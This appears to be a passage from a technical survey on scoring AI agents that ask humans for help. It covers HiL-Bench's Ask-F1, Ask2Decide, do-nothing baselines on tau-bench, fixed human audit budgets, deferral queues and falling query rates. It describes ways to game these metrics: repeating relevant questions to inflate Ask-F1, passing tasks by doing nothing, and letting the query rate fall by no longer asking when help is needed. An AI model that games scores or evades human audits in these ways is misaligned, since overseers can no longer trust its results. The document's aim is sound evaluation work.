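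Random asking is a stronger baseline when an episode has many steps. A novice stuck against a wall may need only one move from the expert, and an agent that asks at random will soon get one. Suppose the expert earns 10 points, the novice earns 5, and an agent that asks on a random tenth of steps earns 8 in the same number of steps. At the average price of 7/12, always asking scores 4.17, never asking scores 5, and random asking scores 7.42. A selective agent that scored 7 would look skilled compared with always or never asking, but it would do worse than random asking.

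### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score how accurately an agent asks questions instead of penalizing each one. The 300 coding tasks in HiL-Bench, published by the company Scale AI, contain 1,131 hidden obstacles, or blockers. Of these, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one database task, for example, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" but isn't told how quick a stop has to be.

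Trinh and colleagues tested never asking when they selected tasks. They kept a task only if models that couldn't ask passed it at most 5% of the time and at least one model that had all the answers passed it close to 90% of the time. They also checked whether an agent could ask all its questions before starting work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description.

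Their main metric, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions

Recall = blockers asked about / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that find a blocker) and recall (the share of blockers found), so it is low if either is low. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and finds four of them. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

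The table gives the main results, again counting a task as passed if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
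| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On the database tasks, pass rate and Ask-F1 rank the models in the same order. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate and the lowest Ask-F1. It asked 4.7 questions per task, against 1.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex, and about three quarters of Opus's questions were irrelevant. Opus passed about six more of the 150 tasks than Gemini, so the reversal could partly be luck. The paper's text gives the best pass rates as 38% for database tasks and 12% for software tasks, while its table gives 39.3% and 9.4%.

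Among the newer models in the paper's appendix, GPT-5.5 has both the highest pass rate on software tasks and the highest Ask-F1, 48%. But Claude Opus 4.7, which has the second-highest pass rate, has a lower Ask-F1 (31%) than GPT-5.4 (36%), which passed 1% of the tasks.

Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first on the online leaderboard from Trinh and colleagues, which doesn't include GPT-5.5, having passed 27.7% of all tasks. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed about 20%, with an Ask-F1 of 30% for GLM and 43% for Gemini. According to the accompanying text, GLM asks fewer questions but uses the answers more efficiently. However, the earlier estimates show that GLM asked more questions than Gemini on the database tasks, and the same calculation gives about three questions per software task for GLM and 2.7 for Gemini.

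### The price hidden in Ask-F1

Ask-F1 has no stated price for a question, but it does imply one. Suppose an agent asks n questions about a task with k blockers, and r of those questions each reveal a different blocker. Precision is r/n, recall is r/k, and the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2r / (n + k)

Asking one more question, with a chance q of revealing a new blocker, raises the agent's expected score only if q is greater than r/(n + k), which is half its current Ask-F1. An agent at 60% should therefore ask only if the chance is more than 30%, while an agent at 20% needs only more than 10%. The threshold depends on the agent's score so far, not on how busy the person answering is.

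Ask-F1 therefore fails the second condition. If questions were free, the agent with 50 questions and 80% recall would be more useful than one that asked a single relevant question. But the single-question agent scores 2/(1 + 5), or 33%, more than twice the other agent's score. The third condition can't be checked on HiL-Bench because every task contains three to five blockers. On a task with no blockers, recall would be 0/0, which is undefined.

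An agent can also raise its score by repeating relevant questions, because the published formula doesn't require them to be about different blockers. If the agent with 50 questions rephrased one of its relevant questions 50 times, 54 of its 100 questions would be relevant, and its Ask-F1 would rise from 14.5% to 64.5%.

The reward that Trinh and colleagues used to train a model doesn't have this flaw. It adds 0.3 for a question that reveals a new blocker and deducts 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or asks about a blocker already resolved. At the end it adds the share of blockers found. The agent with 50 questions would score 1.2 for its four hits, −4.6 for its 46 misses and 0.8 at the end, a total of −2.6. An agent that never asks scores 0. On a task with four blockers, a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of revealing a new one. Training a 32-billion-parameter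 model on this reward improved the model's precision, recall and pass rate on new tasks.

Ask-F1 also ignores the size of the loss that each question could prevent. Suppose one question has a 10% chance of preventing a loss of 50 points, and another has a 90% chance of preventing a loss of 0.2 points. The first saves 5 points on average and the second saves 0.18, so at c = 0.3 only the first is worth asking. Ask-F1 favours the second because it is more likely to be relevant. HiL-Bench limits this problem by including only blockers that an agent must resolve to pass, but few real projects contain only such blockers.

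Even when every blocker is essential, agents with the same pooled Ask-F1 can differ in how many tasks they can pass. Suppose each task has four blockers. One agent finds all four in half of its tasks and none in the rest, while another finds two in every task. If both ask the same number of questions, their pooled Ask-F1 is the same, but the first can pass half of its tasks and the second can't pass any.

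*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds the missing penalty for asking. Its "user-attention cost" penalizes every question, especially those that are hard to read or not worth asking. The evaluator can then compare agents at the same number of questions or the same total cost. The penalty depends partly on a language model's grades for readability and value. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests a policy called Always Ask alongside others, and reports each policy's expected cost and the lowest cost possible. These figures show how much a selective policy reduces the cost of always asking and how much further it could have reduced it.

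### Questions whose answers don't matter

An agent that asks well should leave some facts unknown. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, and an operator knows the missing facts. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask for "any other constraints" and get everything at once.

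A solver calculates the loss from each plan, which is 1 if the plan can't be carried out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The solver also measures how much each hidden fact matters:

Regret of a fact = minimum over all plans of the larger of (loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't)

Regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks when the agent doesn't know a fact. It is zero when the same plan is best either way. In one task, a factory blends sweets for profit. Learning today's price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the regret is zero. Learning the price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret is 0.093.

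The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows, so Tang and colleagues calculate regret twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that knows every other hidden fact. In a task about shared rides, one vehicle has to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 on its own but 0.007 once the agent knows the rest. A 25-minute limit on rides has a regret of 0 on its own but 0.141 once the agent knows the rest.

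Neither figure can be compared directly with a query price c. Regret is computed from the worse of two cases, regardless of how likely each is, so a change that happens every other day has the same regret as one that happens once in three years. To decide whether a question is worth c, the agent also needs the probability of each case.

Of the 235 hidden facts, 95 are "twins". A twin has the same form as a relevant fact but concerns another object, and both of its regrets are zero. For example, in the shared-ride task, the second vehicle must also return early, by 10:40, but the best plan already allows for that. The labels cover only those two states of knowledge, so a twin could still matter to an agent that knows some but not all of the other facts.

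The table shows results for four models. The initial plan is the one the agent submits before any feedback. If the operator rejects it, the agent can revise it up to twice.

| Model | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | Loss, told everything | Loss, initial plan | Loss, final plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 0.029 | 0.603 | 0.424 |
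| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 0.058 | 0.797 | 0.451 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 0.258 | 0.819 | 0.447 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 0.173 | 0.979 | 0.623 |

Subtracting the share of twins an agent learned from the share of relevant facts it learned is a useful check on judgement, because all three trivial agents get about zero. An agent that learns everything has 100% of both, one that never asks has 0% of both, and one that asks at random learns both at the same rate. GPT-6.1 Sol has the largest difference, 11 percentage points, but the 95% intervals for its two shares overlap widely. On 17 larger tasks, it asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins, no better than random asking. The difference between the shares can't replace the score for the plan, because an agent that always asked would get no credit even if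 questions were free.

The initial-plan loss doesn't penalize questions, so it has the same weakness as return alone. A scripted agent that asked about every hidden fact in turn reached the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. The benchmark's only constraint on such an agent is a limit of 15 messages from the operator.

Tang and colleagues also report an "asking gap", the initial-plan loss minus the loss when the model is told everything. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the smallest gap, 0.561, compared with 0.574 for GPT-6.1 Sol, because it plans worse with full information. An agent that submitted only impossible plans would have a loss of 1 in both conditions and so a perfect gap of zero. The gap should therefore be reported with the full-information loss, as Tang and colleagues recommend.

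The final-plan loss makes an agent that never asks look better than it should. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but rejections helped it cut its loss from 0.979 to 0.623. The agent learns something about the true conditions from each rejection, and the operator spends time on it, so a rejection works like a query without a penalty. For this reason, Tang and colleagues use the initial plan for their main score. An evaluator who scores the final plan could instead penalize each rejection.

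The amount of this free help depends on how the operator replies. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator with a simple prompt left it out of only 7% of replies. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted their simulated operator to reply more like people do, which raised its rate of leaving out the fact to 48%.

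### Agents that do nothing

An agent can also neither ask nor act. If each unattempted task in the running example earned nothing and caused no harm, this agent would tie with Always-ask on survival probability, but its net score would be 0, below Never-ask's 700.

Some published benchmarks give a good score to an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Some requests break the company's rules, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The agent passes these tasks if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that returns empty responses passes 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues found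 a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, where a language model acting as judge accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later checked τ-bench's official scorer and found that doing nothing passes 5 of its 115 shop tasks, or 4%. The airline tasks are the larger problem, because doing nothing passes 38% of them. On 50 airline tasks, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort and 10% for DeepSeek R1. It ran its models through different software, so the comparison with 38% is approximate. If the tasks and scoring were the same, DeepSeek R1 passed 5 tasks and doing nothing would have passed 19. DeepSeek R1 must then have failed at least 14 tasks that needed no action, probably by making changes it should have refused.

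Subtracting 38% from every score would hide that kind of error. The evaluator can instead report separate pass rates for requests the agent should carry out and requests it should refuse. An agent that does nothing then scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and one that carries out every request can't do well on the second. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) notes that τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, also has many tasks where the agent should refuse, and that outcome-based and behaviour-based scores differ on them. An unchanged database doesn't show whether the agent checked the rules, so the evaluator should also check that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer why the request wasn't allowed.

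## Scoring under a fixed human audit budget

Checking how an agent worked, as well as what it achieved, takes time, and people can rarely check everything. An evaluator can account for this limit by having people examine only B of the N actions each system takes, with the same B for every system. The score then combines return with the harm in the actions nobody examined.

In an audit, the overseer chooses what to examine. Under a query budget the agent chooses, so an agent that is confident and wrong never asks, and its error goes unnoticed unless the overseer audits that action. Queries are still useful because an agent may know something the overseer doesn't, such as that it guessed a missing account number. Evaluations that treat a model as possibly hostile also use a fixed audit budget.

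### Twenty checks for 1,000 actions

A program gives each action a risk score. People then examine the B actions with the highest scores and stop the harmful ones. The evaluator counts how many harmful actions people caught and how many they missed, which requires a correct label for all N actions. If people examine an action only after it takes effect, catching it doesn't undo the harm and shouldn't reduce the penalty.

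Suppose people can check 20 of 1,000 actions. If they choose at random, they have a 2% chance of catching a given harmful action. If they check the top 20 in a ranking, and the ranking has a 70% chance of placing that action there, they have a 70% chance of catching it. The table applies both rates to Never-ask, which has a return of 900 and 4 expected catastrophes in the running example. The score deducts 50 points for each catastrophe that people miss.

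| Choice of checks | Caught | Missed | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No checks | 0 | 4 | 700 |
| 20 at random | 0.08 | 3.92 | 704 |
| 20 highest-ranked | 2.8 | 1.2 | 840 |

The score deducts nothing for audits because every system gets 20. However, queries also take people's time. If Ask-100 makes 100 queries and gets 20 audits, people look at 120 of its decisions and only 20 of Never-ask's. If a query and an audit take equally long, Never-ask should get 120 audits so that both systems use the same amount of people's time.

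Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove a simple link between the catch rate and the errors that remain:

Error rate among unexamined actions = overall error rate × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − share examined)

In the example, ranked checks lower the error rate among unexamined actions from 0.4% to about 0.12% (0.4% × 0.3/0.98), while random checks leave it at 0.4%. Given the overall error rate and the budget, either figure determines the other, so giving both in a report adds no evidence beyond giving one.

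Measuring a 70% catch rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 80 harmful actions. If each run of 1,000 actions contains 4 harmful ones, that means about 20 runs. An evaluator could save time by planting known harmful actions, but putting all 80 in one run would change the test, because 20 checks could catch at most a quarter of them.

### False alarms and the size of the budget

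With only 4 harmful actions among 1,000, at least 16 of the 20 checks go to harmless ones. False alarms aren't penalized directly, but they can push a harmful action out of the top 20. Suppose a harmful action ranks 15th, and the agent then makes ten harmless backups that the program rates as riskier. The harmful action falls to 25th and nobody examines it, although its score hasn't changed.

Auditors often report precision at K, the share of the K highest-ranked alerts that are real. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) sets K to the number of real anomalies, so a perfect ranking scores 100%. An audit team has to set K to the number of alerts it has time to check. If it can check 20 alerts and only 4 actions are harmful, even a perfect ranking scores 20%.

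A low catch rate can also reflect a small budget. Gulati and Wunder had three language models solve maths problems and then judge their own answers. One ranking used the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The other used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations during the same judgement. The table shows the share of wrong answers that were in the 5% selected for review under each ranking. The last column shows the highest possible share, 5% divided by the error rate.

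| Model and problem set | Error rate | "Yes" probability | Probe | Highest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The probe's catch rate is lowest in the bottom row, yet almost every answer it selected there was wrong. The evaluator should therefore compare rankings on the same set of actions. The number of harmful actions missed is more informative than the catch rate for comparing whole systems, because a system that misses 1 of 2 harmful actions has the same catch rate as one that misses 20 of 40.

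The probe's advantage also depended on the budget. With a 5% review budget, it beat the "yes" probability in all six combinations of model and problem set. At 10%, the difference was statistically clear in four of them. At 20%, the difference was no longer clear for Gemma or Qwen on GSM8K. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the order of two learned rankings reverses as the review budget grows, though the differences are small.

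In an invented example of a larger swap, one ranking puts 70% of harmful actions in the top 20 and scatters the rest at random, while another puts 50% in the top 20 and 95% in the top 100. The first catches more with 20 checks, but with 100 checks it catches 72% and the second catches 95%.

The AUROC, a common summary of a ranking, does not show such differences. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, it depends only on the catch rate averaged over every budget from 0% to 100%, so an 80% budget counts as much as a 5% one. On GSM8K, Qwen's "yes" probability had a slightly higher AUROC than its probe (0.873 against 0.858) but caught fewer errors at a 5% budget. Reporting results at several realistic budgets is better, as *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning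 in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) does for alert budgets from 0.1% to 5% of transactions.

### Catching an error and fixing it

The rankings so far put the most likely errors first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared such a ranking with one that multiplies risk by severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct the error. Their benchmark has 720 answers, half of them wrong, so even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the wrong answers unexamined after 144 checks. The risk ranking left 60.5% and the other ranking left 60.0%, so they were practically tied.

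The risk ranking selected about 43 errors that the reviewer could correct from the available evidence, and the other ranking selected about 102. However, the second ranking left more of the severe errors unexamined, and in the breakdown by error type it missed every answer that overstated the scope of a finding. If reviewers can block a harmful action without correcting it, ease of correction matters less and the risk ranking may be the better choice. Park and colleagues created the errors artificially and set rules for which ones were correctable, so the size of the second ranking's advantage may not carry over to real reviewers.

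The evaluator should also report unused checks. With a fixed budget of 20 checks, a system that flags only 8 actions gets no credit for leaving 12 unused, even if it saves the reviewers time and catches as much harm as a system that uses all 20. If it misses harm, the reviewers could have used the spare checks to look for it. Using some of them on randomly chosen actions would also help find kinds of harm that the ranking always places near the bottom.

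### When checks have to wait

Ranking all N actions requires the overseer to see the whole list before choosing, but actions often arrive one at a time and reviewers have limited hours. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a separate limit for each batch, such as a day's cases, because a workload that is balanced over a month can still overload people on some days.

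*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib et al., 2026) simulates this problem for Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst decides in time, the transfer goes through, and the victim usually can't recover the money. When analyst hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of one rule's alerts expired without review. Scheduling the same total hours to match when transfers arrive cut that to 2%.

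One rule flags transfers above a fixed risk score and blocks the riskiest without review. Another flags fewer transfers when the queue is long.

| Analysts | Victims' money lost, fixed rule | Victims' money lost, queue-aware rule | Alerts expired, fixed rule | Alerts expired, queue-aware rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 12.1% | 22.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 32.0% | 31.4% | 77% | 12% |

The fixed rule is clearly better than the queue-aware rule with six analysts, but the two are statistically indistinguishable with three. The queue-aware rule seemed better with four analysts in a first set of runs, but ten further runs didn't confirm this. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed the analysts' speed and accuracy, and they assumed that analysts stop only 50% to 85% of the frauds they review, depending on the type.

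Reviewers had no time to check the expired alerts, so the evaluator should report them separately from checks that nobody needed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and recording the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers detect.

### Several agents and one person

Queries compete for reviewers' time in the same way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models several agents that each lack one piece of information and share one person. In each period, an agent can search old records for the missing information or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question, and keep working or searching while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Searching, submitting a question and receiving an answer each carry a separate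 fee, and every period a task is unfinished adds a waiting cost.

Suppose an agent has no other work left. The paper's first theorem shows that it should search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. If the person is unavailable after it asks, it should keep searching as long as

chance that the next search succeeds × (answer fee + waiting cost / chance that the person is available) > search fee

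A successful search would save the answer fee and the expected wait. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information, so the agent should eventually stop searching. In one example, the answer fee and waiting cost are both 1, the search fee is 0.1, and the person is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

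The second theorem shows that an agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner. In the paper's example, one search settles whether the records contain the answer, which they do half the time. An agent with no other work should search first, so it needs the person in 50% of cases. An agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. Half the time, the person answers while it works. Otherwise, it searches and withdraws the question if the search succeeds, so the person ends up answering in 75% of cases. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number of answers while lowering the total cost, here from 3.60 to 3.55, so an agent that asks more often may be using the person's time better.

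The value of an answer also depends on which other tasks are waiting. In another example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If task C, which only the person can resolve, is also waiting, the person should answer B first and then C, because a search of the records will probably resolve A. So no priority score calculated from each task alone is always optimal.

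The paper's own policy estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. A third theorem bounds the policy's cost at twice the optimum when no search can succeed. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum. The cost of always asking averaged 31% above the optimum, ranging from 6% when the person was always available to 60% when they were available a quarter of the time.

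A test with GPT-6.1 Sol on procurement tasks gave similar results. When the person had limited availability and searches were costly, the policy asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, with an average cost of 40.3. A version that ignored the delay to other tasks asked all 4 questions and had an average cost of 46.6. Each average covers only ten sets, and the savings varied widely. When the person was always available and searches were costly, the two versions behaved identically.

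### Why a longer queue makes deferral cost more

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out that in standard models of deferral, each deferral has a fixed fee and gets an immediate answer. When reviewers are busy, each post an algorithm sends them also delays others. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate how much this delay adds to the cost of a deferral.

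In their model, a language model answers each query and reports a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the query to experts, who are always right but may have a queue. It should defer when

expected cost of a wrong answer > deferral fee + expected increase in future costs from lengthening the queue

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral, and 0.03 per round for each waiting query. An expert finishes one query in 35% of rounds. The effect is easiest to calculate in the last round, when no more queries can arrive. A query that joins b others takes (b + 1)/0.35 rounds to clear on average, and the first of those rounds carries no penalty. The table uses these figures.

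| Queries already waiting | Average rounds charged | Cost of deferring | Defer if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

An agent that accepts an answer with a 50% chance of being right makes a mistake if the queue is empty, but not if seven queries are waiting. An evaluator who subtracts 0.25 from the score for every deferral would count both decisions as mistakes.

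The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it gets feedback only on queries it defers to an expert. With simple averages, a few early successes could lead it to accept every answer at that level, leaving it no feedback to correct a wrong estimate. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it keeps deferring until it has enough evidence.

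They measure regret against a policy that is given the true accuracies but has the same queue and costs. With K confidence levels and T rounds, KL-PBD's worst-case regret grows as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. If every accuracy is clearly above or below the cut-off for deferring, regret grows as K × log T. Saketos and colleagues also prove that these rates are close to the best possible. Worst-case regret grows with √T rather than T^(2/3) because an unnecessary deferral near the cut-off adds little regret, as in the weather-forecasting problem.

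The experiments tested the algorithm on two sets of maths problems and a set of medical exam questions, using the agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence level. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all its answers agreed. A rule that treated agreement as accuracy did well on the maths problems, but on the medical questions its regret was 20 to 65 times that of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. Accounting for the queue generally helped a lot when experts were slow, but did not help when they answered every query before the next one arrived.

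### When a fixed budget is fairer than a fixed price

A fixed budget is fairer when the number of reviewers can't change and unused time has no other use, because no system can look safer just by using more of the reviewers' time. The evaluator can also compare systems without knowing the budget's shadow price.

A fixed price is fairer when an operator can hire more reviewers or give them other work. A system that rarely causes harm then gets credit for needing fewer checks. With c = 0.3 and L = 50, checking one of Never-ask's actions at random isn't worth the price, because it prevents an average loss of only 0.2 points. The 20 highest-ranked actions have an average 14% chance of being harmful, so checking one prevents an average loss of about 7 points. At a fixed price, selective checking therefore makes sense only if the ranking separates riskier actions from safer ones. *Data Governance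 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point for actions with equal expected harm, where the cheapest policy is to review all of them or none, unless unreviewed errors make later ones worse.

A fixed number of checks can also be unfair when agents divide their work differently. If one agent completes a job in 100 large actions and another takes 1,000 small ones, 20 checks cover 20% of the first agent's actions and 2% of the second's. Giving both agents the same number of reviewer minutes for the same job is fairer. If checks can expire, the evaluator should also give both the same staff schedule, task arrival times and deadlines.

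## Falling query rates as a measure of autonomy

An agent that learns from the oracle should need it less over time. Developers therefore often present a fall in questions or human interventions as evidence that a system can work alone. But the number can also fall because the agent no longer asks when it should.

### What "sublinear" means

Let Q(T) be the number of queries an agent makes in its first T decisions. Its average query rate is Q(T)/T, and Q(T) is sublinear if this rate approaches zero as T grows. For example, an agent that makes T^(2/3) queries makes 100 in its first 1,000 decisions (10%) and 10,000 in its first million (1%). The total number of queries grows a hundredfold even though the rate falls to a tenth.

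The average query rate includes the frequent early queries, so it overstates the current rate, which is the figure needed to plan next month's staffing. If an agent makes T^(2/3) queries over T decisions, its current rate is two thirds of its average. After a million decisions, the average is 1% and the current rate is about 0.67%.

A query rate can also fall without approaching zero. If it drops from 10% to 2% and stays there, Q(T) eventually grows in proportion to T. That may be the right behaviour, because some tasks may always need the oracle. An agent that queries less often than such tasks occur must be guessing on some of them.

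### Estimating the decay from logs

If Q(T) grows roughly as T^b, the evaluator can estimate b from the query counts at two points in the log:

b = ln(Q(T₂)/Q(T₁)) / ln(T₂/T₁)

If an agent has made 100 queries after 1,000 decisions and 10,000 after a million, b is ln 100 / ln 1,000, or 2/3. The value is 1 if the query rate is constant and 0 if the agent has stopped querying.

An early estimate of how fast an agent's query rate falls may not hold. Suppose that over T decisions an agent makes 3√T queries while it learns its task, and also keeps asking about another 1% of decisions indefinitely, because they depend on facts that only the oracle knows. Its query rate falls at first, then levels off near 1%.

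| Decisions | Queries so far | Average rate | b since the previous row |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 31 | 31% | |
| 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% | 0.58 |
| 100,000 | 1,949 | 1.9% | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,000 | 1.3% | 0.82 |

An evaluator who extended the trend after 1,000 decisions would predict about 4,100 queries in the first million, less than a third of the true number. Estimating b separately for successive parts of the log is better than fitting one line to all of it, because the separate estimates show b rising, which reveals the permanent 1% query rate.

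Low rates are also hard to measure. If an agent queries the oracle 10 times in 1,000 decisions, the 95% interval for its query rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and it is wider if queries come in bursts.

### Proofs that queries become rare

We can learn things about some idealised agents from theory that we can't learn from a log. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor, like those of Kosoy and of Plaut, Zhu and Russell. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. With a pessimism setting β of 0.95, it considers the most probable worlds that together make up 95% of the probability, and finds the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them.

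The agent then randomly draws one world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates the reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of deferring to its mentor approaches zero, while its expected reward becomes at least as good as the mentor's. They don't prove how fast the probability falls. A query rate of 1/log₁₀ T after T decisions approaches zero, but it is still 17% after a million decisions.

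The same agent has a safety guarantee. For any catastrophe that has never happened, the agent's list of possible worlds includes one that matches the real world until the catastrophe and gives zero reward afterwards. As long as the agent is considering that world, any action that causes the catastrophe has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes the catastrophe for the first time is at most (1 − β)/p, where p is the probability it initially gave that world. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Raising β can only lower the worst-case values, so in any given situation the agent defers at least as often as before.

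The guarantee holds only if the real world is on the agent's list of worlds, the catastrophe is simple enough for the agent's models to detect, and the mentor does not cause it. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is practical to compute only when that list is very simple.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a rate at which queries fall for an agent that only imitates its mentor. The agent keeps several plausible models of the mentor, takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns it, and queries with the remaining probability. If one model assigns 70% to action A and 30% to action B, and another assigns 50% to each, the agent picks A 50% of the time, picks B 30% of the time, and queries the other 20%. As the models come to agree, it queries less.

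They prove that the sum of the cubed query probabilities over an infinite run has a finite expected value. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of queries in T steps is then at most a constant times T^(2/3). The active bandit's worst-case regret also grows as T^(2/3).

The constant in the bound can be enormous. In one simulated example, the agent learns to recommend restaurants to three clients and has about half a million models of its mentor. If all the models start equally likely, the bound allows a query at every step until about 10^50 steps. The simulated agent queried far less, averaging 487 queries in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

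The overall query rate was 1.5%, but on five eighths of the steps no client wanted anything and every model selected no action. On the roughly 12,300 steps where a client wanted a recommendation, the rate was about 4%. Including many trivial decisions makes any agent look more autonomous, so the evaluator should count only decisions where the agent could plausibly have needed help.

### An agent that stopped paying to look

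*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment in which the agent always receives its reward but has to pay to observe which state it has reached. If it doesn't pay, it estimates the state from earlier transitions. On an 11-state chain with a fee of 0.05 per measurement, the agent replaced all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes.

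On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, each measurement carried a fee of 0.01 points and reaching the goal earned 1 point. By the end of training, the agent averaged 10.50 measurements in 18.52 steps per episode. Q-learning, a standard method, measured at every step but took 13.99 steps. Compared with Q-learning, the first agent saved about 0.035 points in fees per episode but took about 4.5 more steps. Steps carried no charge, but a charge of 0.008 points per step would have cancelled the saving.

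The designers also influenced how quickly measurement declined by giving measuring a higher starting value than estimating, an advantage that the fee gradually reduced. The agent could not directly check whether its estimates were accurate. When moves on the chain sometimes went the wrong way, an agent with a low starting value for measuring stopped measuring too soon, lost track of where it was, and needed more steps and more measurements on average.

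### Four explanations for a falling rate

The reassuring explanation for a falling query rate is that the agent has learned. For example, it may have asked about refunds until it knew the refund policy, and now it handles them correctly.

An agent's query rate may fall because its tasks have become easier rather than because it has become more autonomous. Suppose an agent queries the oracle on 30% of hard tasks and 2% of easy ones. If the share of hard tasks falls from 50% to 10%, its overall query rate falls from 16% to 4.8%, although its behavior on each type of task hasn't changed.

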